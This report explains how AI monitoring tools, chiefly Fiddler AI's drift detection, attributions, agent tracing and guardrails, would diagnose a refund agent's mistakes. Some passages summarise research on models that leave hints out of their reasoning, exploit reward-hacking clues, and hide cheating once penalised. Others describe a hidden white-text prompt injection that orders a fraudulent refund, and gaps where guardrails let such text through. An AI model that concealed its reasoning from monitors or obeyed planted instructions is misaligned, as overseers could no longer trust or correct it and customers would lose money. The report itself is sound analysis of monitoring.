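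A 73% loss rate means that the rival's answer was usually better, perhaps only slightly, not that accuracy fell by 73%. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the large general models many businesses build on, and the prompts date from April 2023 to May 2024. The study is more relevant to a company that has trained a small model on its own customers' messages than to one that rents a large model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

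### Dividing a score among its inputs

After an alarm, an engineer wants to know which of the drifting inputs matter. Fiddler scores each input by multiplying its drift by its impact on the model's predictions. If income has drifted by 0.17 and has an impact of 0.30, its score is 0.051. If the applicant's web browser has drifted by 0.60 but has an impact of only 0.01, its score is 0.006, so the engineer should look at income first. Fiddler calls this score a heuristic, and it is a sensible way to rank inputs for investigation.

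Fiddler AI's *Global Explainability* defines an input's impact as the average change in the prediction, up or down, when the software removes that input at random. The software must be able to run the model to compute this. In July 2024, Fiddler AI's *Release Notes* (2024) announced an option for customers to upload their own impact figures, partly in response to complaints about the size of model files and the work of setting them up. According to Fiddler's current documentation, customers now have to upload these figures to see impact in the drift table, which otherwise shows a dash.

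Impact is an average over many predictions, but a refused applicant wants an explanation of her own. Fiddler AI's *Point Explainability* describes tools that explain single predictions using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here, the model's inputs are the players and its score is the payoff.

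Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from her income and her debt. The score is 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone, and 0.60 with both. Together the inputs raise the score by 0.50, and we want to know how much of that increase is due to each.

Each input's contribution depends on which comes first. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20, and debt then adds 0.30. If debt comes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all possible orders. Income therefore gets (0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.30, debt gets (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20, and the two add up to the 0.50 to be explained. Separately, the inputs would have added only 0.30. The other 0.20 comes from combining low income with high debt, and the method splits it evenly between the two inputs.

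Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four conditions at once:

- An input that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal amounts.
- The amounts add up to the whole difference in the score.
- If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and 30 have more than a billion. In practice, the software tries a random sample of input orders and averages the results.

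For neural networks, a method called integrated gradients takes less computation. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published it at Google in 2017. The software moves in small steps along a straight line from a baseline set of inputs to the real one. At each step it measures each input's gradient, the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. It then averages each input's gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in that input. If the score in the loan example rises smoothly, as 0.10 + 0.20 × income + 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × income × debt, with each input going from 0 to 1, the method also gives 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. It doesn't work for decision trees, whose scores jump at certain values and are flat everywhere else.

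### Compared with whom?

A loan model can't run without an income, so "debt alone" in the example has to mean the applicant's debt combined with someone else's income. The attributions depend on whose income is used.

Taly had moved to Fiddler by 2019, when he and a colleague examined this problem in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019). They found that existing methods all filled in missing feature values from a reference group and differed only in which group they used. Each method was justified by the mathematical properties of Shapley values, yet they gave different explanations for the same prediction.

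Their simplest example is a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the company's data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP, the best-known explanation method, attributed 0.05 of the recommendation to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model doesn't use lifting. SHAP, as originally defined, filled in a missing value from applicants who matched the known one. Since every good lifter was a man, the missing sex was always filled in as "male", and lifting received half the credit. A variant called KernelSHAP, which drew the missing value from all applicants, attributed 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. An auditor who relied on the original version would have underestimated the model's discrimination by half.

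Merrick and Taly also trained a model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and looked at a high-income borrower whom it would have refused. The model estimated her risk of default at 0.28.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the comparison group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
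| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A refusal letter based on the first column would mention her new accounts and perhaps her address. One based on the second would also mention her debts, credit score and income, even though the model and its score for her are the same in both. Merrick and Taly prefer the second comparison, and they are surely right for a refusal letter, since the borrower wants to know how she differed from the people who got loans. A risk manager studying the whole portfolio might reasonably choose the first, so the software can't select a comparison unless the purpose of the explanation is specified.

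Averaging attributions can also hide large effects. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution for one prediction because its positive and negative effects cancelled out. In more than 60% of the individual comparisons, it had the largest effect of any input. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15 rentals, too wide to show whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. On the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

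*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) went further, arguing that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. It counted an input as irrelevant if it appears in no minimal set of inputs sufficient to fix the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which shares its main title with Merrick and Taly's earlier paper, accepted that current uses of Shapley values have flaws but proposed to repair the definition and keep the method. Attributions remain useful for finding out what a model relies on, if someone has chosen the comparison deliberately, but they don't show whether the model is right to rely on it. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns users of its tools that attributions reveal only the patterns a model has found and can't by themselves establish that the model is fair.

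Attributions can also improve drift detection. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposed tracking changes in a model's attributions, and found that this revealed more about changes in the model's behaviour than tracking its inputs or predictions did. A change in applicants' web browsers would barely affect the attributions if the model ignored browsers. This method would still miss the recession, because neither the inputs nor the model had changed.

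### Why an agent is different

All these methods rely on a model that reads a fixed set of inputs once and returns one number, unlike the furniture shop's refund agent, which paid out $89 for a lamp because it had read last year's returns policy.

Drift measures would probably have missed the mistake. The old and new policy pages differ in one number, 60 days versus 30, so their embeddings would be nearly identical. When an agent's text does drift, the agent itself may be the cause, because each step adds to what the model reads at the next. If its search terms change, it retrieves different documents, which lead to different tool calls, and an engineer watching the averages would see all three change together.

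Attribution runs into a more basic problem. Computing Shapley values for four inputs (the customer's message, the order record, the policy page and the shop's instructions) would require running the agent from the start for each of 16 combinations. The model may answer differently from one run to the next, so each combination needs several runs, with a dummy payment service to avoid issuing real refunds. Without the policy page, the agent might search for another document or ask the customer a question, leaving no refund decision to score. If the calculation did work, it would assign much of the refund to the policy page, which would help but would not reveal that the page was out of date.

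Fiddler AI sells both kinds of monitoring. It offers drift detection and explanations for predictive models, and a view of agents that runs from the whole application down to a single step. An engineer investigating the lamp refund would start with the agent view, because she has to find the step where the wrong page came in before she can ask what effect it had.

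## Recording what an agent did, and what the record says about why

Instrumentation is code that makes a program, such as the furniture shop's refund program, report its own steps. Whether CrowdStrike can deliver what it promised when it announced the Fiddler purchase depends largely on how much instrumentation a business has installed and what that code records.

### Collecting the steps

Developers who built their agent with a popular toolkit such as LangChain have the least to do. They add a single call to connect Fiddler AI's library to the toolkit, and the library then records every model request and tool use. Developers who wrote their agent in plain Python put a one-line marker, `@trace`, above each function they want to record. The library then records the function's inputs and result, and when it started and returned. Developers working in Java, Go or JavaScript have to write the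 reporting code themselves, using OpenTelemetry.

OpenTelemetry is a free standard for recording what a program does and sending the record to a monitoring tool. It was formed in 2019 from two older projects, and companies used it to follow requests through websites well before they applied it to agents. Fiddler built its own libraries on it. A business that has instrumented its agents with plain OpenTelemetry can send the records to a competitor of Fiddler without redoing that work, which should reassure customers who are nervous about CrowdStrike as an owner.

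The standard doesn't make everyone use the same names, however. Fiddler's *Server-Side Semantic Mapping for Consistent AI Observability Across Frameworks* gives the example of input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and its provider charges for. Their count is named `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` in one convention, `llm.token_count.prompt` in another and `ai.usage.promptTokens` in a third. Fiddler's software recognises more than 140 such names, translates them when the records arrive, and keeps the originals for debugging. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development", so the names may change again.

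A tool's default settings can matter more than the names it gives to the data it records. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to capture what people and models write. A refund program that follows them may therefore record that a model call took 1.5 seconds but none of the text. Fiddler's Python library records inputs and outputs unless a developer turns this off. According to AWS, the default records on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, cover only the agent's memory, and developers must add instrumentation to see the rest.

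Fiddler's *Agentic Observability* says that recording slows an application by less than 5% and that records appear within one or two minutes, which is soon enough for an investigation.

### Spans, traces and sessions

A span is the record of one step, such as a call to the model or a search. The spans from a single request form a trace and share the trace's identifier. Most spans also include the identifier of the span that started them, which lets the software draw the trace as a tree.

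A session groups the traces from one conversation or job. If the customer writes back the next morning to ask when her money will arrive, the agent's reply is a new trace in the same session. All the refund program's sessions belong to one application.

Fiddler describes the full hierarchy as application, session, agent, trace and span. The agent's position in that order is approximate, because one trace can involve a supervising agent and several others that it calls. In practice, the agent's name is a label on each span. Other companies use much the same hierarchy with different names. OpenAI, for example, calls a trace a "turn".

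The span for the shop's policy search might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Does Fiddler require the customer to supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The refund program's identifier | Yes |
| Type of step | Tool | Yes |
| Tool | search_policies | No |
| Input | "returns time limit" | No |
| Output | Last year's returns page | No |
| Timing | Started at 10:42:07, took 0.3 seconds | No, the library records it |
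| Status | Ok | No |
| Agent and session | refund_agent, conversation 5521 | No |

According to Fiddler's *Span and Resource Attributes*, the software rejects a trace that lacks either of the two required fields, but it accepts a trace with no inputs or outputs. A span for a model call can hold the model's name, the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation, the reply and the token counts. Fiddler can also attach scores from its own models to a span.

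The status field is easy to misread. "Error" normally means the code failed, for example because a database did not respond. "Ok" means the step finished, whether or not its result was useful.

### Finding the outdated page

The lamp refund might produce the trace below. The model asks for two tools at once, and the agent's span encloses six others.

| Span | What went in | What came out | Seconds |
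|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | The customer's message | The email to the customer | 5.9 |
| Model call | The shop's instructions and the message | Requests to look up the order and search the policies | 1.2 |
| Order lookup | The order number | A lamp, $89, delivered 45 days ago | 0.1 |
| Policy search | "returns time limit" | Last year's page, which allows 60 days | 0.3 |
| Model call | Everything so far | A request to refund $89 | 1.5 |
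| Refund | The order number and $89 | "Accepted" | 0.8 |
| Model call | Everything so far | The text of the email | 1.9 |

Every span has the status "Ok". The servers had spare memory, the databases responded quickly, and the payment service reported no errors. The program's search for a returns policy also worked, in that it found one.

The shop's accountant notices a refund 15 days past the limit and tells an engineer, who has received no alarm about it. To find the trace, she opens Explorer, the part of Fiddler's product that lists every span in a table, and searches for the order number. According to Fiddler's *Explorer*, the search term can be any run of 3 to 64 characters in the inputs and outputs of models and tools. Clicking a matching row opens the whole session as a tree.

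She reads backwards from the payment, looking for the earliest step that had good inputs and a bad output, which is often some distance from where the trouble appeared. The refund tool paid what the model had requested, so the mistake came earlier. The model had a delivery date 45 days ago and a limit of 60 days, so a refund was correct on those facts. The delivery date matches the courier's records, which leaves the policy search, whose output is dated last year. Microsoft's *Design root cause analysis for agent failures* gives the example of a retailer whose completed checkouts fall by 15%. Customers are giving up at the payment step, but an investigation finds nothing wrong with the payment agent.

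The trace doesn't show why the search returned the old page. Perhaps nobody uploaded the new one, or the document store holds both and the search program ranks the old one higher. The span contains only what the search returned, so the engineer has to look in the store.

She can, however, test whether the page caused the refund. She copies the input to the second model call and runs that call 20 times with last year's page and 20 times with this year's, leaving out the payment tool so that no money moves. If the model grants the refund every time with the old page and refuses it every time with the new one, the old page almost certainly caused the refund. A model that grants up to about 14% of such refunds could still refuse 20 in a row, so a cautious engineer would run more. This test takes much less work than calculating Shapley values for the whole agent, because the trace has already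 narrowed the search to one input at one step.

Next she wants to find every other refund that relied on the old page. Searching for a sentence from that page should find them, if she extends the time range beyond the default of seven days. Explorer is still a public preview, and it can't yet filter for traces in which a policy search comes before a refund, or export the results in bulk, so she may have to open the sessions one at a time.

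To catch the next outdated page sooner, the shop's developers could add a custom field, such as the age in days of each page the search returns. Fiddler can raise an alert when the age passes 180, but only if they send it as a number, because Fiddler stores text values as text and can't set numeric alerts on them. Age is a crude test, since a five-year-old policy may still be good, but it would have caught this outdated page.

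Fiddler's *Root Cause Analysis at Every Step of Your AI Agent Workflow* demonstrates an easier way to start. An employee clicks on a chart of faithfulness scores, which measure whether answers match the documents the model read. This brings up the spans behind the chart, and from there he opens a full trace. The lamp refund would probably not stand out on that chart, because the agent's answer matched its document exactly.

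Fiddler offers two companion scores for agents that look up documents. One measures whether the documents are relevant to the question, and the other measures whether the answer addresses it. Last year's returns policy is relevant to a question about returns, and the email answered the customer, so the refund would probably score well on all three. As Fiddler describes them, none of the scores depends on whether a document is still in force. The product can also measure accuracy, but only if someone supplies the right answers, which a shop that uses an agent for refunds is unlikely to have for every case.

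Many retrieval faults are easier to spot than an outdated policy. In a debugging guide from Langfuse, a competitor, someone asks about rate limits and the agent replies with billing information. The trace shows that the search applied a billing filter and returned documents with similarity scores near zero. An outdated policy is worded almost the same as the current one, so its similarity score would be high, and a reviewer would have to know that the policy had changed to spot the fault.

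### How complete the record is

CrowdStrike promised that businesses would see what every agent did. In the lamp case the shop can, because its developers recorded every step and kept the text. Several ordinary choices could have left the shop unable to see what the agent did.

Sampling can leave an action out of the record. Busy applications produce so many spans that Fiddler lets customers keep a random share of traces, and an example in its documentation keeps 10%. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that the shop has no record of the lamp refund. Long conversations are less likely to be recorded in full, because the software chooses each trace separately. If a conversation has three traces, the chance that the shop has all of them is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

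Developers may also switch off the recording of inputs and outputs to protect customers' privacy. They can cap the length of each field, and one of Fiddler's examples sets the limit at 8 KB, or perhaps 1,300 words. A returns policy can be longer than that, in which case the engineer couldn't read the end of it. A short program may finish before sending its last batch of spans. A background task may lose its session's identifier, and Explorer can't open the tree for a span without one.

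Steps that nobody instrumented are harder to notice, because they don't leave a blank row in the table. Suppose the shop's developers wrote backup code that issues refunds through a second payment company when the first is offline, and forgot to put `@trace` above it. The trace of a run that used the backup would look complete but contain no refund. Fiddler's library also keeps its records separate from any other OpenTelemetry tracing in the same program, which prevents conflicts but means that spans from the payment team's own monitoring won't appear in Fiddler.

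A span can also mislead because it holds whatever the developer's code puts in it. Fiddler's *OpenTelemetry Quick Start* includes sample code for a travel agent that books hotels and flights. In the field for the model's output, the code stores the words "Called tools and received", which the model never wrote, followed by the booking results. This loses little in the sample, because the spans for the booking tools show what the model requested. But developers copy sample code, and an engineer reading that field could mistake the program's text for the model's output.

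The shop can check for gaps by comparing its traces with a record that the refund program doesn't write. If the payment company's statement lists 412 refunds for a day and Fiddler has 409 refund spans, three refunds are missing from the traces. Falcon's sensor could provide another check from outside the program. CrowdStrike claims "complete execution visibility" for the endpoint, but for the lamp refund the sensor would record little more than a connection to the payment service.

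CrowdStrike's promise is therefore realistic when a business has built and fully instrumented an agent and keeps all the traces. The word "every" is harder to justify, because a business that rents an agent from another company sees only the steps that company chooses to report.

### Whether written reasoning reveals why a model acted

The engineer and the customer may mean different things when they ask why the agent granted the refund. The engineer wants to know which input led to it, and she can find that out from her reruns. A customer the shop refused to refund may want to know the agent's reasons, meaning how the model got from what it read to what it did. Traces contain much weaker evidence about those reasons.

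Fiddler says that its tracing captures why agents "make particular decisions". The fields it lists for a model call cover the instructions, the conversation and the reply, but none is specifically for reasons. A business may instead have the model's written reasoning, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. This may be incomplete, because some providers, including OpenAI, have given customers a summary in place of the full text.

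For the lamp, the reasoning might read "delivered 45 days ago, limit 60 days, so eligible". Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's behaviour. (This is a different property from the one Fiddler's faithfulness score measures.)

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to a computer system, the rates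 were 41% and 19% respectively. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

The same team then trained models in six settings where a planted clue let them earn a reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the clue on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

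A refund agent could behave in the same way. If a customer writes, "Your colleague already promised me this refund," that sentence might change the model's decision even if its written reasoning cites only the returns policy. An engineer who relied on the reasoning would check the policy page and find nothing wrong. She would do better to delete the customer's sentence and run the model call again to see whether the decision changes.

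Other tests give much lower figures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions without planted hints, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments can't have been what settled the answer. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned only a quarter of the hints, so no single number describes how far to trust a model's reasoning. Contradictions are rare in the better models, but a consistent model can still leave out something that influenced its answer. These models are well over a year old, and their successors may do better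 or worse.

Training can make the problem worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the task. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

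A business that rents a model usually can't find out whether the developer penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. Unusually clean reasoning records could be a result of such a penalty.

An engineer can still use a trace to find faults. She found the outdated page by comparing each step's input with its output, without needing the model's explanation of its reasoning. The shop's program recorded those inputs and outputs, and training a model to write different reasoning doesn't change them.

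The reasoning is worth keeping too. Before the OpenAI researchers introduced the penalty, they had a second model look for cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiments with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, its reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. This is more encouraging for long and difficult jobs than for a refund, which a model can probably decide without writing anything down.

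If the reasoning mentions a colleague's promise, the engineer has a useful lead, but she can't rule the promise out just because the reasoning omits it. CrowdStrike claims that customers will understand why an agent acted. That is fair if it means they can find the input responsible and confirm it with a rerun, but it goes well beyond the evidence if it means they will know the model's reasons.

### What it would take to prove an agent stayed within its task

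To prove that an agent stayed within its task, a business needs to know what the task allowed, who gave permission and when. An ordinary trace may contain none of this. Fiddler has no standard field for a permission, an approver or the version of a rule. The closest things its library can record are the shop's instructions to the model and the list of available tools. An auditor could learn from the list that the agent was able to issue refunds, but not whether the shop had limited them to $100 or wanted a supervisor to approve each one.

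If the lamp refund's trace recorded both the policy in force that day and the page the agent read, it would show whether the refund broke the rules, though people could still disagree about who was to blame.

A clear record of permissions would help even more with the $890 prompt injection. If the shop's rule is that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, a program can compare the two card numbers and flag the refund if they differ. Without the rule, someone has to read the trace and decide whether a refund to a new card is suspicious. It may not look suspicious, because honest customers also lose their cards.

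Businesses can add such fields themselves. Fiddler's users can filter and count a custom field attached to a single span, but one attached to a whole session appears only in a side panel. If the shop's developers attach the approver's name to the session, an auditor can look it up for one refund but can't list all the refunds that nobody approved.

The source of the entry is even more important. Suppose the refund program fills in "approved by the store manager" using text that the model produced. The entry then shows only that the model produced those words, perhaps because a customer had typed them. A safer design would have a separate approval system issue a number, which the payment service would check before paying and record in its own log. An auditor could then compare the trace with other records. Accountants have long insisted, for much the same reason, that the person who approves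 a payment should not be the person who makes it.

Gaps in the record also matter more here than in the search for a fault. The engineer needed only one good trace to find the outdated page, but the shop needs every trace to show that the agent never exceeded its task. If an auditor checks 1,000 refunds chosen at random and finds no violation, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a shop that makes 200,000 refunds a year, there could still be about 600 violations.

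Otto describes Fiddler's output as records that can be used in audits, which is a more modest and fairer description than CrowdStrike's. He also quotes Kurtz saying that "the model did it" is not an answer when a regulator or a board asks what an agent did. With a good trace, the company can answer that the agent refunded the lamp because its search returned last year's policy. Someone will probably have to look outside the trace, in old emails for example, to find out who allowed the agent to make refunds without a supervisor.

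## Scoring and blocking text while an agent runs

A trace helps an engineer only after a payment has gone out. Fiddler sells Guardrails to stop payments such as the fraudulent $890 refund before they happen. Most of the scores come from its Centor models, which are small language models tuned to rate text instead of writing it. Fiddler called them Trust Models until 19 May 2026, according to Fiddler AI's *Product Releases* (2026).

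### What the models score

Fiddler AI's *Guardrails* describes three Centor models. The safety model gives a text eleven scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as violent, hateful, illegal and "jailbreaking", which means trying to talk a model out of its rules. The faithfulness model compares an answer with the documents supplied for it and returns one score. A score below 0.5 means the documents don't support the answer. The personal-data model lists each name, address or card number it finds, with its position, so that other software can black it out. Guardrails also looks for passwords and access keys, using fixed rules for about 42 known formats rather than a language model.

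In one of Fiddler's own examples, a message from someone promising to wreak havoc on the world scores 0.119 for "harmful" and less in every other category. Fiddler used to suggest blocking anything above 0.1, which would have stopped this message. Since Release 26.13, the default threshold has been 0.5, which would let it through. Fiddler recalibrated the model in the same release, and the sample scores may predate that change. Fiddler warns that customers who kept the old threshold will now block harmless text.

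In another example, an answer calls Yorkshire terriers and Cavalier King Charles spaniels small breeds of companion dogs. The source text describes both as small but never uses the word "companion". Most readers would accept the answer, but it scores only 0.194, while the mistaken lamp refund email would pass.

Fiddler AI's *Guardrails FAQ* lists English as the only supported language. A shop with many Spanish-speaking customers would have to test the scores itself before relying on them.

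### From a message to a decision

When a customer writes to the furniture shop, the refund program first sends her message to the safety model. If the highest of the eleven scores is at or above the threshold of 0.5, the program replies that it can't process the request, and the agent's language model never reads the message. Otherwise the program passes the message to the agent. Once the agent has drafted its email, the program checks the draft for personal data and for faithfulness to the policy page.

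If the shop's developers connect to Fiddler directly, Fiddler returns only the scores, so the developers have to write the code that blocks the text. They should also store every result, as Fiddler AI's *Guardrails Quick Start* recommends, so that they can count the mistakes and adjust the threshold. A shop that already sends its model calls through a gateway can have the gateway request the scores and block the text.

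The guardrail would read the hidden instruction to refund $890 to another card, even though it is written in white text on a white background. But the instruction might not score highly, because a refund request isn't violent or hateful and only the jailbreaking score could catch it. A fixed rule that compares the two card numbers would be more dependable. The shop also has to check the documents and tool results that reach the model later, because an attacker can hide instructions there too.

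If a check fails or takes too long, the version built into Nvidia's toolkit lets the input through, according to NVIDIA's *Fiddler Guardrails Integration*. Several of Fiddler's gateway connections did the same until Release 26.30. They now block unscanned text, including text over the 50,000-character limit, unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to Fiddler AI's *Product Releases*. Blocking is the better default against attackers, but a fault in the guardrail can then stop the shop's legitimate refunds too.

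The same release added checks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They block a developer's prompt if it contains a password or personal data. If Claude's answer contains either, they prompt Claude to rewrite it.

### Using a large model as the judge

A business can instead give the text to a large general model with a written question, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The shop might ask, "Does this message request a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order?" None of the eleven safety categories covers such requests. Fiddler lets customers add their own judges. According to Fiddler AI's glossary, its diagnostic scores for agents that look up documents also rely on outside general models, not Centor models.

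General-purpose language models are slow when used as judges. Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) timed a faithfulness check at 8.2 seconds with GPT-4o and 0.12 seconds with Fiddler's own model. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured 7.88 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering, and less than 0.1 seconds for the lightest classifiers. Both general-purpose models are now old, and a current one that gives a verdict without reasoning would probably be much faster.

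The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Fiddler's test, its small model judged faithfulness better than GPT-4o. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* found that general models handled borderline cases better when they reasoned, and that some light classifiers were faster but less accurate. Fiddler's product now combines the two approaches. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Centor Models* describes an optional feature that sends text unlike the training data to a larger general model for a second check. This is sensible, but it implies that the small models are weaker on unfamiliar text, which an inventive attacker is likely to send.

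Fiddler argues that Centor models protect privacy because they can run on the customer's own machines, so no text goes to an outside company. This applies only to customers who install the software there. Toolradar's *Fiddler AI Pricing 2026* (2026) lists that option under the Enterprise plan, while the cheaper Developer plan runs on Fiddler's servers. If the shop's agent already uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI already receives its customers' messages, so using another OpenAI model as the judge reveals little more. The argument is much stronger for a hospital that runs its whole agent in-house, although the hospital could also run a general model with downloadable weights as its judge.

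### The "Trust Tax"

Fiddler uses the name "Trust Tax" for the fees a business pays an outside provider to judge its agents' work. Fiddler AI's *TCO Calculator for Evaluations* estimates the fee for one trace as

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × number of checks

It counts 70% of the trace's tokens as input and 30% as output. For Centor models, it includes only the cost of the chip (GPU) that runs them, which is $0.8048 an hour, or about $7,050 a year. It assumes that one GPU can score a piece of text with up to 1,000 tokens in 100 milliseconds, or 864,000 pieces a day.

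The 70/30 split overstates the judge's cost. A judge reads the whole trace, including everything the agent wrote, so its provider charges the cheaper input price for all of it. The judge's own output is a verdict, which can be very short. The table applies Fiddler's formula to traces of 2,000 tokens with three checks each, using Fiddler's June 2026 prices for two OpenAI models. It then repeats the calculation for a judge that reads the trace plus 200 tokens of instructions and writes 50 tokens.

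| Yearly cost | 5,000 traces a day | 100,000 traces a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, Fiddler's formula | $5,600 | $113,000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, short verdicts | $2,800 | $55,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Fiddler's formula | $20,500 | $411,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, short verdicts | $10,300 | $205,000 |
| Centor models on one GPU | $7,050 | $7,050 |

Fiddler is still right that large businesses would spend less on a GPU than on outside judges. At 100,000 traces a day, even the corrected bill for GPT-5.4 mini is 29 times the cost of the GPU. At 5,000 a day, GPT-5.4 nano is cheaper than the GPU on either calculation, and Fiddler acknowledges that outside judges may cost less in small deployments. Its figure for the larger business is optimistic, though, because the work would fill 69% of one GPU only if it arrived evenly around the clock. Customers tend to be active at the same hours, so the business would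 probably need a second GPU.

Fiddler makes bolder claims elsewhere. Its *Hidden Costs of Calling External LLMs* puts the cost of calling outside models at about $260,000 a year for 500,000 traces a day and $2.6 million for 5 million, and says Fiddler's own models cost the same at both volumes. But by the calculator's formula, even one check on one short piece of text per trace would take one GPU at the lower volume and six at the higher. Fiddler's *Total Cost of Ownership for Evaluating Agents* claims savings of up to 98% against outside models that check only a tenth of traces. The saving depends heavily on which outside model a business would otherwise have used.

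The calculator can also add the cost of incidents that a business misses by checking only some of its traces. Suppose a business has 5,000 traces a day, one in 10,000 contains an incident, and each incident costs $25,000. If it checks a tenth of its traces, the calculator adds $4.1 million a year to its costs. For Centor models, the calculator always adds zero, because it assumes that they catch every incident in the traces they check. No detector does that, and this assumption affects the total far more than the price of a GPU does.

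*LLM evaluation costs*, by Fiddler's competitor Arize, recommends scoring a sample of traces and using expensive judges only for uncertain or consequential cases. Sampling works for measuring quality, since 500 traces a day are plenty for estimating how often an agent gets things wrong, but a guardrail has to check every message it might need to block.

Fiddler's own prices are harder to establish. In late 2025, Fiddler AI's *Pricing plans* gave no dollar amounts and specified an annual commitment. Wyse's *Fiddler AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026), last checked on 26 April, lists free guardrails, a Developer plan at $0.002 per trace and an Enterprise plan priced by quote. Toolradar listed the same prices in February. Fiddler AI was using different plan names by July, so these prices may be out of date. AWS's *Fiddler AI (Lite Version)* lists a year of monitoring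 for one model at $24,000, with no language-model features.

At $0.002 per trace, the Developer plan would cost $3,650 a year for 5,000 traces a day and $73,000 a year for 100,000 a day. Fiddler's calculator excludes platform fees from both sides of the comparison, which is reasonable when the alternative is another company's paid platform. But the bill on this plan would still rise with traffic, which is Fiddler's main complaint about outside judges.

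### How long the checks take

Fiddler gives several figures for the delay.

| Fiddler's source | Delay per check |
|---|---|
| Current page on Centor models | Under 80 milliseconds |
| Guardrails FAQ | Under 100 milliseconds |
| 2025 benchmark, headline claim | Under 100 milliseconds |
| 2025 benchmark, measurements | 105 to 120 milliseconds |
| Guide for developers | About 100 to 300 milliseconds |

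Fiddler may have made its models faster since its April 2025 benchmark. The guide's higher range probably includes the time text takes to travel between the customer's application and Fiddler's software, since Fiddler's FAQ page advises customers with slow checks to keep the two on the same network. A business planning a product should use the guide's range until it has measured how long its own checks take.

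The lamp refund involved three calls to the language model and took 5.9 seconds. Checking the text before and after each call would mean six checks, which would add about half a second at 80 milliseconds each. An agent with a longer job might need 50 checks one after another, which would add 4 seconds at 80 milliseconds each, or 15 seconds at 300 milliseconds each.

The shop can run the safety and personal-data checks on one message at the same time, but it can't check a model's answer until the model has written it. Fiddler also suggests letting the application carry on while a check runs. This is safe while the agent is only drafting an email, but if the agent issues a refund before the check finishes, the guardrail can record a mistaken refund but not prevent it. CrowdStrike's own product for controlling agents, Falcon Guardian, also has prompt checks, and running both sets one after the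 other would add to the wait.

Fiddler calls its guardrails the fastest in the industry, but research models can be faster. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a small model that took about 22 milliseconds on an AI chip. It flagged 1 of 238 harmless texts, compared with 85 for an untuned model, and missed 6 of 369 violations. The test came from the model's developers and used text from the field they had tuned it for, so it mainly shows how much tuning can help a small model on familiar material.

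### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate guardrail can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a business receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The guardrail catches 950 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 8.7% of the 10,940 alarms are real, and 50 attacks still get through.

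Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below shows the same detector, and the figures in the other rows are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Total alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 800 | 999 (0.1%) | 1,799 | 44% |
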